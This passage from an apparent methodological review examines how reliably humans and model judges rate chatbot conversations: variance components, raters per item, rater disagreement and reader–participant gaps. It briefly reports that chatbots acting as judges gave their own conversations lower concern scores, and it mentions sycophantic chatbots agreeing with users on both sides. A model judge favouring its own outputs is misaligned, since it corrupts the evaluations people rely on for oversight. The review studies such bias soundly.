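This is about 2.5 when h is 4 and about 4 when h is 10. For 180 units at h = 4, 30 conversations with two readers each would have a reliability of 0.87. If the user is simulated and people do the reading, h is close to zero, so one reader per conversation is best, provided the simulated conversations are realistic enough to be worth scoring.

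If participants score their own chats, nobody has to read the transcripts. If scoring takes them almost no extra time, the total for 100 live conversations is 100h, which is less than the total for the first design whenever h is below 1.25. The variances may differ between participants and readers, however.

Efficient designs with one rater per conversation can't produce the separate variance estimates that researchers need when deciding whether to use such a design. It therefore makes sense to start with a small pilot in which several people read the same transcripts and some scenarios are run more than once, and then spend the remaining money on new conversations. Having two raters read a random part of the main study, as in ABC-Eval, also helps.

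The pilot still has to be large enough to estimate how much raters vary, and five raters are very few for that. Even if researchers could measure each rater's severity exactly, an estimated variance of 0.15 from five raters would be compatible with a true variance anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.2. A D study that treats the estimate as exact will look far more precise than it is.

### Three runs with each simulated patient

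*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, a test that repeats whole conversations. A language model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user, each combining one of five conditions, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. Every simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, and also scored it for other risks.

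The intraclass correlation (ICC) across the three runs was 0.75 for a single run and 0.90 for the mean of three. The researchers also asked 27 doctors to rate single exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. For the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors rated, the ICC was only 0.31.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the conversations were reliable and the doctors were not. For the 0.75, the item is a pairing of one simulated user with one chatbot, and its three scores come from different conversations that the same judge read. The figure drops if the chatbot or the simulated user behaves differently from run to run, but not if the judge is too strict or marks down one chatbot's style, because the judge does so equally in all three runs. A consistent bias against one chatbot's style even raises the ICC, because it looks like a real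 difference between chatbots.

Both doctors read the same text, so variation in the chatbot's replies could not have lowered the 0.31. The figure is lower because doctors differ in severity and standards. They also had less information than the judge, since they saw one exchange without the rest of the conversation. A narrow range of examples can't explain the low figure, because the researchers chose exchanges evenly across the judge's ten score levels.

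In generalizability terms, the first study varied the conversation but not the rater, and the second did the reverse. Neither figure estimates how closely two doctors would agree if each read a different run. Their agreement would probably be lower than both figures if they again rated single exchanges.

In another check, the study's lead author, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the conversations in full. The ICC between these scores and the judge's was 0.73. Weilnhammer and colleagues call this strong absolute agreement, but they used ICC(3,1), which ignores whether one rater scores consistently higher than the other. The psychiatrist had also helped design the test, so other clinicians might agree with the judge less.

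The paper's significance tests allow a rough split of the variance in the judge's scores for concerning behaviour. About 31% came from the chatbot, 30% from the type of user, 11% from how particular chatbots handled particular users, and 28% from differences between repeated runs. The last figure is close to the 25% implied by an ICC of 0.75. On these estimates, one run with each of the 30 users would rank the chatbots with a reliability of 0.96, and three runs would raise it only to 0.98. The repeats were much more useful for describing how one chatbot treats one kind of user, where the average of three runs is clearly more reliable than a single run.

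The chatbots were also easy to rank because they differed so much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, and the next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.0. Scores for today's leading models could be much closer together.

Repeating the conversations also can't correct a judge that favours one system. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested for this by having four of the nine chatbots act as judges. Each gave its own conversations concern scores about 0.9 points lower, on average, than the other three judges gave them. This bias is an example of the sr term and would remain after a thousand runs. The main results avoid the problem because the main judge was not one of the nine chatbots. GPT-5.2, a second judge from another company, gave similar overall risk scores, with a correlation of 0.91.

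### Runs, scenarios and judge reruns

*EVA-Bench* ran four voice agents through 213 customer-service and workplace scenarios, repeating each scenario five times, and had a model judge score every run three times. It then split the variance in each agent's scores to separate differences between runs from differences in the judge's scores for the same run. The table shows the lowest and highest share of variance from each source across the agents.

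| What was scored | Scenario | Run | Judge rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping replies short | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Moving the conversation forward | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Keeping to the facts and rules | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Saying names and codes correctly | 0–21% | 69–80% | 10–28% |
| Hearing names and codes correctly (two agents) | 20–26% | 68–72% | 6–8% |
| Completing the task (no judge) | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |

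On the measures that needed a judge, the run accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance and the judge for 6% to 38%. This is strong evidence for repeating conversations, because a single run per scenario would leave the largest source of variation unmeasured. The task completion result is especially convincing because software, rather than a judge, checked whether the agent had made the right changes to a database.

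*EVA-Bench* describes the judge's contribution as minimal, which fits the 6% of variance but not the 38%. For short replies, the high share is less serious than it looks, because the scores hardly varied and the judge's inconsistency was only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For moving the conversation forward, the inconsistency was roughly three times as large, so it may be worth having the judge score each run several times.

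The developers attribute the variation between runs to the agents' own behaviour, but part of it must come from the simulated callers, which can also change what they say. The developers replaced 12% of the runs after automatic checks caught callers departing from their instructions, but ordinary differences in wording would have passed those checks. In Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy test, the simulated user accounted for most of the divergence between runs. To separate the agent's variation from the caller's, researchers would need to have the agent reply repeatedly to identical user messages, which is possible one turn at a time but not for a whole live conversation.

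Agents also differed in which scenarios they had trouble with. In a separate analysis, the interaction between agent and scenario made up 4% to 18% of the variance, with a median of 11%. Using more scenarios reduces this error, but repeating the same ones does not.

For their tests with accented callers and background noise, the developers used three runs per scenario instead of five, which let them cover more scenarios. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing some of the five runs and comparing the results with the average of all five. For task completion, the typical width of the 95% interval was 0.085 with one run and 0.034 with three. But this method always gives zero uncertainty at five runs, so it also understates the uncertainty at three. Adjusting for this gives a width of about 0.054 with three runs. Three runs may still be enough to compare agents whose scores differ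 by 0.1 or more, though the adjusted width also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

### Rerunning one judge and changing the judge

The judge's share of the variance in *EVA-Bench* comes from asking the same model to score the same conversation again, so it measures the judge's consistency and leaves out how another judge would score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns against reporting such reruns as the reliability of the scorer. A judge that gives the same scores every time gets a reliability of 1.000, even if slightly rewording its instructions would change those scores.

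Changing the judge can affect a score much more than rerunning the same judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three model judges decide whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using several versions of the instructions. Differences between the judges, including disagreements about particular replies and differences in how the instructions affected them, made up 73% of the variance of the average safety score. Repeating the same call to the same judge contributed less than 0.5%.

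These percentages are not comparable with those from *EVA-Bench*, which describe single scores. Messing's describe an average over 141 replies, and averaging cancels most of the random noise but not the error that all the scores share. For the same reason, adding replies to a study with one judge narrows the usual confidence interval without reducing the error from having picked that judge, so the interval becomes more likely to miss the true value.

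Messing then used a D study to compare 360 designs by cost. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination, with eight repeats, cut it by only about another 5% at 120 times the cost. MMLU, however, is a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a judge, and about 80% of its variance came from the questions. Repeating each question three times instead of adding new ones made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as under the best design. Researchers therefore can't safely copy the number of judges or repeats from another study, and need to run their own pilot.

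### How many ratings each item needs

Other studies have examined how many people should rate each item, and some recommend far more than one. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to real ratings of offensive or toxic posts. They used it to simulate human ratings and two AI models, one that matched the human ratings and one that was slightly worse. They then checked when a significance test could tell the two AI models apart. Five to ten ratings per item, more than most studies collect, were often too few. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 ratings per item.

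This result differs from the budget example, where one rating per conversation was best, because the researchers want to estimate different things. Homan and colleagues mainly measured how far each model's average rating of an item was from the human average. If too few people rate an item, the human average is inaccurate, which usually makes even a good model look wrong. These errors don't cancel across items, because a distance can't be negative, whereas in a system's average score, one rater's overly high score can offset another's overly low one. When Homan and colleagues instead counted how many items each model won, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

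*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supports spreading the ratings. It tested how well a few of a panel's labels for emotions in dialogue predict the rest. Spreading a fixed number of labels across all the items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A second extra label for an item was worth less than half as much as the first.

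Homan and colleagues treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if new people rated each one. In practice, the same people usually rate many items and bring the same severity and tastes to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including rater identity in the analysis. They took a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had rated for safety, and resampled it in two ways. One method drew ratings separately for each conversation, and the other drew raters with all their ratings.

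Tracking which ratings came from the same rater made it harder to detect a difference between two models. For the distance measure, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In a set of toxic comments, where the same people rated each batch of 20 comments, the best number rose from 9 to 20. The total number of ratings needed for a significant result in that set doubled for some measures and rose fivefold for others.

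The evidence is stronger for the increase in the total than for the increase per item. Above ten ratings per item, Pandita and colleagues tested only 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the rise from 9 to 20 skips only one tested value, 10. When the gap between the two models was smaller, the best number for the toxic comments rose only from 8 to 10, but the total needed still rose by a factor of 2.5. For simple accuracy, one rating per comment was best with or without tracking, and the total still rose fivefold.

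The variance model explains why an analysis that tracks raters needs more of them. If the same five people rate 20 comments, their severity and preferences affect the ratings of all 20. Averaging out these effects requires new raters rather than more comments for the same five.

The items in these studies are finished texts, so none of the estimates includes the variation between conversations. In a live study, the nearest equivalent of an item is one system with one scenario. Forty ratings per item could mean that 40 people read one transcript, or that 40 people each hold their own conversation. Either average could be used to estimate how the system handles the scenario. With the invented variances, the error variance of that estimate would be about 0.42 for 40 readings of one transcript, because averaging over readers doesn't reduce the 0.40 from the conversation. It would be about 0.03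 for 40 separate conversations.

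## The case for keeping disagreement instead of averaging it away

Generalizability theory counts a rater's personal standards as a source of error. Some researchers object that raters may differ because they hold different values, or because the question has more than one right answer. A low agreement coefficient would then be a result worth reporting, and a single consensus label would hide it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

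*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Only 36% of the White raters called it unsafe, against 70% of the Black raters. A consensus label would therefore depend on who happened to be on the panel. At those rates, a majority of three White raters would call the reply unsafe about 30% of the time, and a majority of three Black raters would do so 78% of the time.

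However, one example is weak evidence. Only 25 White and 23 Black raters took part, and chance alone would probably produce several gaps this large among the 350 conversations they rated.

### More than a hundred raters for each conversation

The ratings come from a dataset called DICES, which Pandita and colleagues also used to study the effect of rater identity. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) started with 8,000 short conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They selected 350 and had 123 people in the US rate all of them. Another 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item.

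To rate the 350 conversations, the researchers aimed to recruit equal numbers of people from 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic groups. But after they removed 19 people for poor work, only two White millennials remained, according to *GRASP*, a reanalysis by Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023).

DICES contains reader ratings, since the raters judged the chatbot's last reply in conversations that other people had held. They answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied company policy more strictly.

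### What the multilevel models found

Homan and colleagues combined both sets of conversations, which had over 100,000 overall ratings from 252 people. They fitted multilevel models, which give each rater and each conversation its own baseline and estimate how ratings vary with the rater's background.

Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. The odds of an unsafe rating were about half as high for East Asian women as for White men, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a problem. The severity of the conversation also affected some groups' ratings more than others'. The estimated chance of an unsafe rating from Indigenous raters rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the chance for White raters rose by 11 points. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters. Its finding about age is also unusable,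 because the paper is inconsistent about whether older raters gave more or fewer unsafe ratings.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from demographics. In the model fitted to all the data, background and the phase of data collection together explained about 30% of the variance. The phase made the largest difference, perhaps because the third phase contained more harmful conversations. Background alone could explain much less of the variance.

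### Matching raters to the people concerned

If people's backgrounds affect what they notice, it may make sense to choose raters from the group that a reply concerns. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, did this for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. When a conversation targeted a particular group, such as Black women, they planned to have two members of that group read the transcript. These raters used a four-point scale, from "definitely not" to "definitely", to judge whether the chatbot had broken a rule, and explained their ratings in writing.

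If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third rater, also matched to the group, read the transcript and both explanations, then gave a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings. The third rating is useful for making a decision, but it shouldn't count towards inter-rater reliability, because the third rater has read the other two raters' explanations.

Some people outside the targeted group also rated conversations. For hate speech, raters from the targeted group found a violation in 50% of cases and other raters in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could explain. The paper's combined figure for other raters is 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and neither is consistent with the 41% it reports for each rule. The two groups mostly read different conversations, so the hate speech gap may partly reflect what they read.

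The written explanations better show why raters differed. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while other raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. Some disagreements were unrelated to identity, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 overall, so raters often disagreed even with matching.

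### When one rater would accept two answers

Raters can also disagree when none of them has a firm view. Suppose a user asks for a joke to read out at a friend's fortieth birthday, and the chatbot calls the friend a bald has-been. A careful rater could reasonably label the reply toxic if they take the word to mean insulting, or not toxic if they take it to mean likely to hurt someone, since the friend may well laugh.

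Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They distinguish the set of answers a rater would accept, called the response set, from the single answer that a form forces the rater to choose. For a yes/no question, the response set can be "yes", "no" or both. Their model is

O = Fθ

where θ gives the share of raters with each response set, F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each answer, and O gives the resulting share of each answer. If 30% of raters accept only "yes", 40% accept only "no" and 30% accept both and choose at random, 45% will answer "yes". But 60% would have accepted "yes".

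The same 45% could also come from a group in which 45% accept only "yes" and 55% accept only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, researchers can recover the response sets from the forced answers only if the form has a separate option for every possible set. Here, the form would need a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it when both answers are reasonable.

### Checking a model judge against forced answers

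People usually check a model judge by comparing its labels with human labels. Indeterminacy can lead people using this check to pick the wrong judge. In an invented example, every rater, human or model, must answer yes or no to whether each of 100 replies is toxic.

| Kind of reply | Number | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly toxic | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes to 25, no to 15 |
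| Clearly not toxic | 30 | No | No | No |
| Either answer is reasonable | 30 | No | Yes | No |

Judge A and the people agree on which answers are reasonable for every reply, but when both yes and no are reasonable, Judge A says yes and the people say no. Judge A therefore matches only 70% of their labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Judge B misses 15 clearly toxic replies, yet it matches 85% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.67. A company that wants to remove every reply that could reasonably count as toxic would still do better with Judge A, which flags all 70 such replies and no others, than with Judge B, which flags only 25 of them.

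Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the choice between forced human answers and response sets matters, using eight model judges and 11 rating tasks. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on agreement with forced answers and Mistral Small ranked second to last. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching human decisions about what to filter.

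But the researchers had to assume the human response sets in this test, because the datasets contained only forced answers. They varied the probability that a person who gave one answer would also have accepted the other, and based the range on the judges' own behavior, which varied widely. The 30% therefore shows how large the error could be, and the usual error may be much smaller. All eight judges are also old by now.

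Some evidence suggests that people often have one answer in mind. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose several labels. They chose a single label in 83% of responses, so most of the variation was between people. Raters may less often have one answer in mind when they judge vague qualities like toxicity, but researchers would need to ask them to find out.

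Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when two answers seem right or, failing that, letting them tick every acceptable answer. For existing datasets, researchers can take a small sample and collect both a forced single choice and all acceptable answers for each item. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the judge's spread of answers with the human spread rather than with the majority label.

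### Why many researchers still want one label

The more traditional approach treats disagreement as noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes methods for resolving it, including majority votes, discussion, a tie-breaking annotator and removing items that people disagree about. These methods assume that each item has one correct label. That assumption is reasonable for a question such as whether a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a medicine, because a rater who missed the error does not have a different perspective worth preserving.

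Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. The 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed included some who rushed and some who gave every conversation the same label. Smaller lapses are harder to spot, and the rule for overall ratings magnifies them. With 16 questions per conversation, a rater who wrongly ticks "yes" 1% of the time will rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Removing careless raters risks also removing people with sincere minority views, since both may disagree with other raters unusually often. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement as one sign of carelessness, but they checked response patterns by hand before removing anyone. A researcher who removes people mainly for disagreeing can't then use the remaining ratings to show how much people disagree.

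A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and Weidinger and colleagues argue that red teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations. Both are still possible when the ratings are kept separate. For example, a developer could block a reply if most raters in any one group call it unsafe, instead of requiring a majority overall. But this rule gives a lot of power to small groups, in which two or three careless raters could change the result.

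The hardest objection to answer is that a stable view and a random mistake look the same in a single rating. Adding raters doesn't solve this. DICES has 104 raters per conversation but only one overall rating from each, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from noise.

### Telling a stable view from noise

The most direct way to test whether disagreement is noise or a real difference of view is to have the same person rate the same transcript again, after enough time to forget the first rating. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend reporting each rater's agreement with themselves alongside agreement between raters. Suppose different raters agree with each other at 0.20. If they agree with their own earlier ratings at only 0.25, most of the disagreement is noise. If they agree with themselves at 0.80,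 they have fairly stable views that differ from other people's.

Repeated ratings also help separate the two parts of e in the variance model, which are a rater's taste in single conversations and random error. The invented variance for e was 0.60. Half the average squared gap between a reader's two scores for the same transcript estimates the variance of the random error. If it were 0.20, the remaining 0.40 would be stable taste.

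The evidence on people's consistency is mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of model responses and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their scores changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Yet correlations between annotators were only 0.45 for meaning and 0.47 overall, compared with 0.69 for form. This suggests stable differences of opinion about meaning, although an average change and a correlation are not directly comparable. The test would be clearer if the same coefficient measured both annotators' consistency with themselves and their agreement with each other.

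Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, found much less consistency. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role of each segment in the story, then repeated this twice over periods of weeks to months. Cohen's kappa between the expert's sets of labels was 0.17 to 0.29, even though the expert had invented the labels. A study of one person reading ancient myths is weak evidence about raters of chatbots, but if DICES raters were this inconsistent, noise alone could explain most of their disagreement. Careful raters can also be inconsistent, because someone who finds two answers acceptable may pick a different one each time.

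Another test is to compare agreement within groups of raters with agreement between groups. Random mistakes should lower both about equally, whereas shared values should make people agree more with their own group than with others. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran this test on the 350 DICES conversations, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement within groups and Wong and colleagues' cross-replication reliability to measure it between groups. They then shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times to see how often random groups would give equally extreme results.

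White men agreed with each other at 0.218 and with everyone else at 0.173, and only their ratio of the two figures remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asian women agreed less with each other (0.073) than with everyone else (0.134), so knowing that a rater is an Asian woman does little to predict her view. Each of these groups had only nine members. Among race-and-gender groups whose internal agreement differed significantly from chance, the highest agreement was 0.238, for Latine women. Most of the disagreement in DICES was therefore between people of the same race and gender, and the test can't show whether it came from noise or from individual values.

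Written reasons can help distinguish real disagreement from mistakes. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that when two annotators gave the same kind of reason, they usually chose the same label. Reasons can also reveal false agreement. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of cases. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had annotators judge in a second round whether each explanation supported its label, so they could reject their own mistakes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) used interviews to trace disagreements among three psychiatrists to different clinical philosophies. People can invent a justification for a careless choice, so reasons are most useful alongside a repeated rating.

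| Source of disagreement | When the same rater judges again | What the written reason tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | Little detail, or details that don't fit the transcript |
| Several acceptable answers | The answer may change, and the rater accepts both if asked | A case for either answer |
| Different values | The answer usually stays the same | A principle that other raters reject or weigh differently |
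| Unclear instructions | The answer may stay the same until the instructions change | A different reading of the rule |

### When raters also steer the conversation

All these tests are harder to interpret for live chats, because raters with different values also say different things to the chatbot. Someone worried about racism may ask about it and get a bad reply, while someone else asks for a recipe and has no complaints. Their scores will differ even if they would give any single transcript the same score.

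Steering can hide disagreement too. Suppose two people with opposite views on immigration each ask a sycophantic chatbot about it, and it agrees with both. Each gives it 5 out of 5 for fairness. Their scores match, but each might give the other's conversation a 1.

If a participant holds a second conversation instead of rereading the first, a change in score could come from the chatbot as well as the participant. Comparisons between groups have a similar problem, because people in the same group may ask similar questions and get similar replies. That would raise agreement within the group even if every group had the same standards.

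Researchers can separate differences in the groups' standards from differences in their conversations by having members of each group read conversations held by both groups. If the gap in scores depends on who is reading, the groups have different standards, and if it depends on who held the conversation, they were treated differently or asked for different things. A developer who wants to know how well a chatbot serves each group should still report the full gap from the live chats, since users experience both effects together.

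## Does a reader judge the same thing as the person who took part?

*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 recent papers on chatbots. In 16 of them, raters only read the chatbot's replies, and in two, raters held the conversation themselves. If readers and participants judge different things, close agreement among readers doesn't show that they measured the user's experience.

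In *GAUGE* (2026), three people independently read 150 conversations between task-performing agents and customers simulated by language models, and scored them for satisfaction. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, which is high for this field. Yet the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations the readers rated as satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). The readers' ratings therefore had no visible connection with whether the customer got what they came for. Real customers might have been just as satisfied, but there were no human customers in these conversations to ask.

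### Direct comparisons on older chatbots

Finch and Choi took 100 conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which members of the public talk to university chatbots. They chose 20 at each user rating from 1 to 5, and one of the two researchers rated them all again. Cohen's kappa between this expert and the users was 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 when ratings were grouped as low (1 or 2) or high (3 to 5). This implies that the expert gave the same score as the user in about 30 conversations and a rating in the same group in about 60. The expert was also harsher, giving 56 low ratings compared with the users' 40.

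Finch and Choi treat this as preliminary support for the view that only the person a chatbot is talking to can tell whether a social conversation worked. One reader can't establish that, because two readers might have agreed with each other just as poorly. The chatbot also came from the researchers' own team, so the expert presumably knew its weaknesses better than most readers would.

A fair test has to measure how well readers agree among themselves. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* makes this possible because it had four groups rate conversations from the ABC-Eval collection: the 46 students who had held them, eight other students, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. The table gives alpha for overall quality and the average alpha across all eight qualities they rated.

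| Who is compared | Overall quality | Average of eight qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Participating students and reading students | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Participating students and crowdworkers | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Participating students and developers | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Reading students and crowdworkers | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Reading students and developers | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Crowdworkers and developers | 0.33 | 0.21 |
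| Two crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Alpha between groups rarely passed 0.5 on any quality. It was 0.28 between participating and reading students and 0.27 between reading students and crowdworkers, who had all only read, so the 0.28 is little evidence that taking part changes a person's judgment. Across the eight qualities, alpha averaged 0.21 between participants and the three groups of readers, and 0.24 between the groups of readers. Most of the disagreement between participants and readers in this study is therefore the ordinary disagreement between any two people.

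The gap was widest for emotional understanding, where agreement averaged 0.17 between participants and readers and 0.30 between the groups of readers. Participants should know more about this kind of quality, but with so few groups the gap could be chance. The students were also chatting about whatever they liked, with little at stake. People who need something from a conversation may have more private knowledge to use when they rate it.

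### When users had a real question

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), 51 users asked questions of their own in 1,131 conversations over 45 days. Twenty-five people played the part of an AI search assistant and looked up the answers, so the results describe human replies. Users rated their satisfaction from 0 to 4. Nine readers, working in groups of three, then tried to rate each conversation from the user's point of view.

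When all three readers gave the same score, the user's score matched it in 62% of cases, or 91% if "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" count as one grade. The 91% is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most users were satisfied. When only two readers agreed, the user's score matched theirs in 48% of cases and the third reader's in 37%.

The researchers then had the readers reconsider their scores and discuss them as a group. Fleiss' kappa among the readers rose from −0.13 to 0.96, but the share of conversations in which their combined score matched the user's rose only from 33% to 35%. The published proportions fit a set of 159 conversations, probably the ones on which the readers had first disagreed, which would explain the negative initial kappa. If so, these were the hardest cases, and the low match with users doesn't describe the whole collection. The result is still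 strong evidence that readers can reach a consensus without getting much closer to what the user thought.

Differences in how harshly users score don't explain the result. Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations that the same user had scored differently, and checked whether readers ranked them in the same order as the user. Before the discussion, the orders matched for 71% or 77% of pairs, depending on how the researchers combined the readers' scores. After the discussion, they matched for 71% or 72%.

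Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) obtained much better results with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*. Eight users tried to achieve 30 set goals, such as playing music or booking a film. They rated each reply separately for half of the goals, and the whole interaction up to that point for the other half. Annotators then listened to the recordings and gave ratings in the same way.

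For single replies, the annotators' scores correlated at 0.94 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the users' scores. For the interaction so far, these correlations were 0.26 and 0.36. Part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.36 comes from the annotators' inconsistency, because random errors in their scores lower any correlation with the users' scores.

The average of three readers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.98 for single replies and 0.51 for the interaction so far, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the matching reliability, a correction like the one in normalised cross-replication kappa, gives 0.77 and about 0.50 respectively. If both comparisons used the average of three readers, noise in the readers' ratings accounts for roughly a third of the fall in correlation. The rest could come from noisier user ratings or from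 a real difference in what people were judging.

The high figure for single replies also depended on an easy task. Annotators rated how far Alexa had satisfied the user's goal, which is usually clear when someone asks for a song. The researchers also told them to use what the user did next, such as repeating the request or sounding annoyed, as evidence about the reply.

### Tests with recent models

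All of these systems predate current language models, and the best direct test on newer ones is a small pilot reported in *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026). Eleven people held 200 live conversations with language models on topics such as money, friends and politics. Afterwards, they answered yes/no questions about every reply, covering what the model had done and what they would have wanted it to do. They also ranked three versions of each reply: the original, one the model had revised to suit their preferences, and one they had written themselves.

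Three readers tried to predict these answers for seven of the conversations. They picked the reply the participant preferred in 50%, 63% and 72% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. On the yes/no questions about what the participant wanted, they were right 74% to 81% of the time. They also disagreed with each other, with kappas of −0.02 to 0.23 on the preferred reply and 0.38 to 0.51 on the yes/no questions. As with the older chatbots, some of the gap between readers and participants is ordinary disagreement between raters.

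One of the three readers had taken part in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, he matched 80% of his own yes/no answers, compared with 73% of other people's. He picked the reply he had originally preferred in 60% of pairs, slightly less often than he guessed strangers' preferences (64%), and he did not reproduce his earlier rating of how well the model had suited him. One conversation is very little evidence, but if it is typical, participants' ratings contain a lot of noise that no reader could be expected to predict.

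Lubrano and colleagues also had eleven language models read all 200 conversations and predict the participants' answers. Every model predicted answers about what the chatbot had done more accurately (83% to 86%) than answers about what the participants wanted (77% to 83%). This fits the idea that behaviour is easier to see in the text than wishes are, but the difference is smaller than one might expect.

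Results are similar for ratings from real customers. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) used GPT-4.1 to estimate satisfaction from transcripts of support conversations at a consumer-goods company. Over 385 conversations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the customers' own ratings. Excluding conversations where the two ratings differed by at least two points raises the correlation to 0.91, but dropping the cases that don't fit would improve any correlation. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of analysis, though they acknowledge that the higher figure does not validate the method.

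### Why the scores differ

Hong and Potteiger's most useful evidence comes from the 83 chats in which the model's estimate of the customer's satisfaction differed widely from the customer's own rating. In 39, the model's score was too high, mostly because the chatbot was polite and fluent but never finished the job. One customer who asked where to buy a product and got more general guidance gave a 1, while the model estimated a 4. In the other 44, the model's score was too low, usually because the problem was still unsolved when the chat ended. One customer whose free sample had not arrived gave a 5 after the chatbot opened a case and promised an answer within two working days.

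In both examples, the model read the words correctly but weighed them differently than the customer did. But Hong and Potteiger inferred the customers' reasons from the transcripts, and nobody asked the customers.

Other differences arise because readers lack information, such as a goal the user never stated or stated only in part. In Li, Cao and colleagues' *PersonaCUABench* (2026), language models with detailed personal profiles asked agents to do tasks on websites, then rated the results. When the agent met every requirement on the official checklist, these simulated users gave the top score only 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the request came without a profile. One simulated user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's special offers and gave 2 out of 5 to a list of meat options that passed three of the four checks. Simulated users can show how such a gap could arise, but not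 how often it arises with real people.

Readers also sometimes miss goals that are in the text. In the *AttuneBench* pilot, readers selected what the participant had been looking for, such as advice or a chance to vent. Of the goals that either the reader or the participant selected, both selected only 7% to 19%. On the full set of conversations, the best model reached 71%, so the transcripts must have contained more clues than the readers used. Lubrano and colleagues suggest that the readers may simply have selected too few goals.

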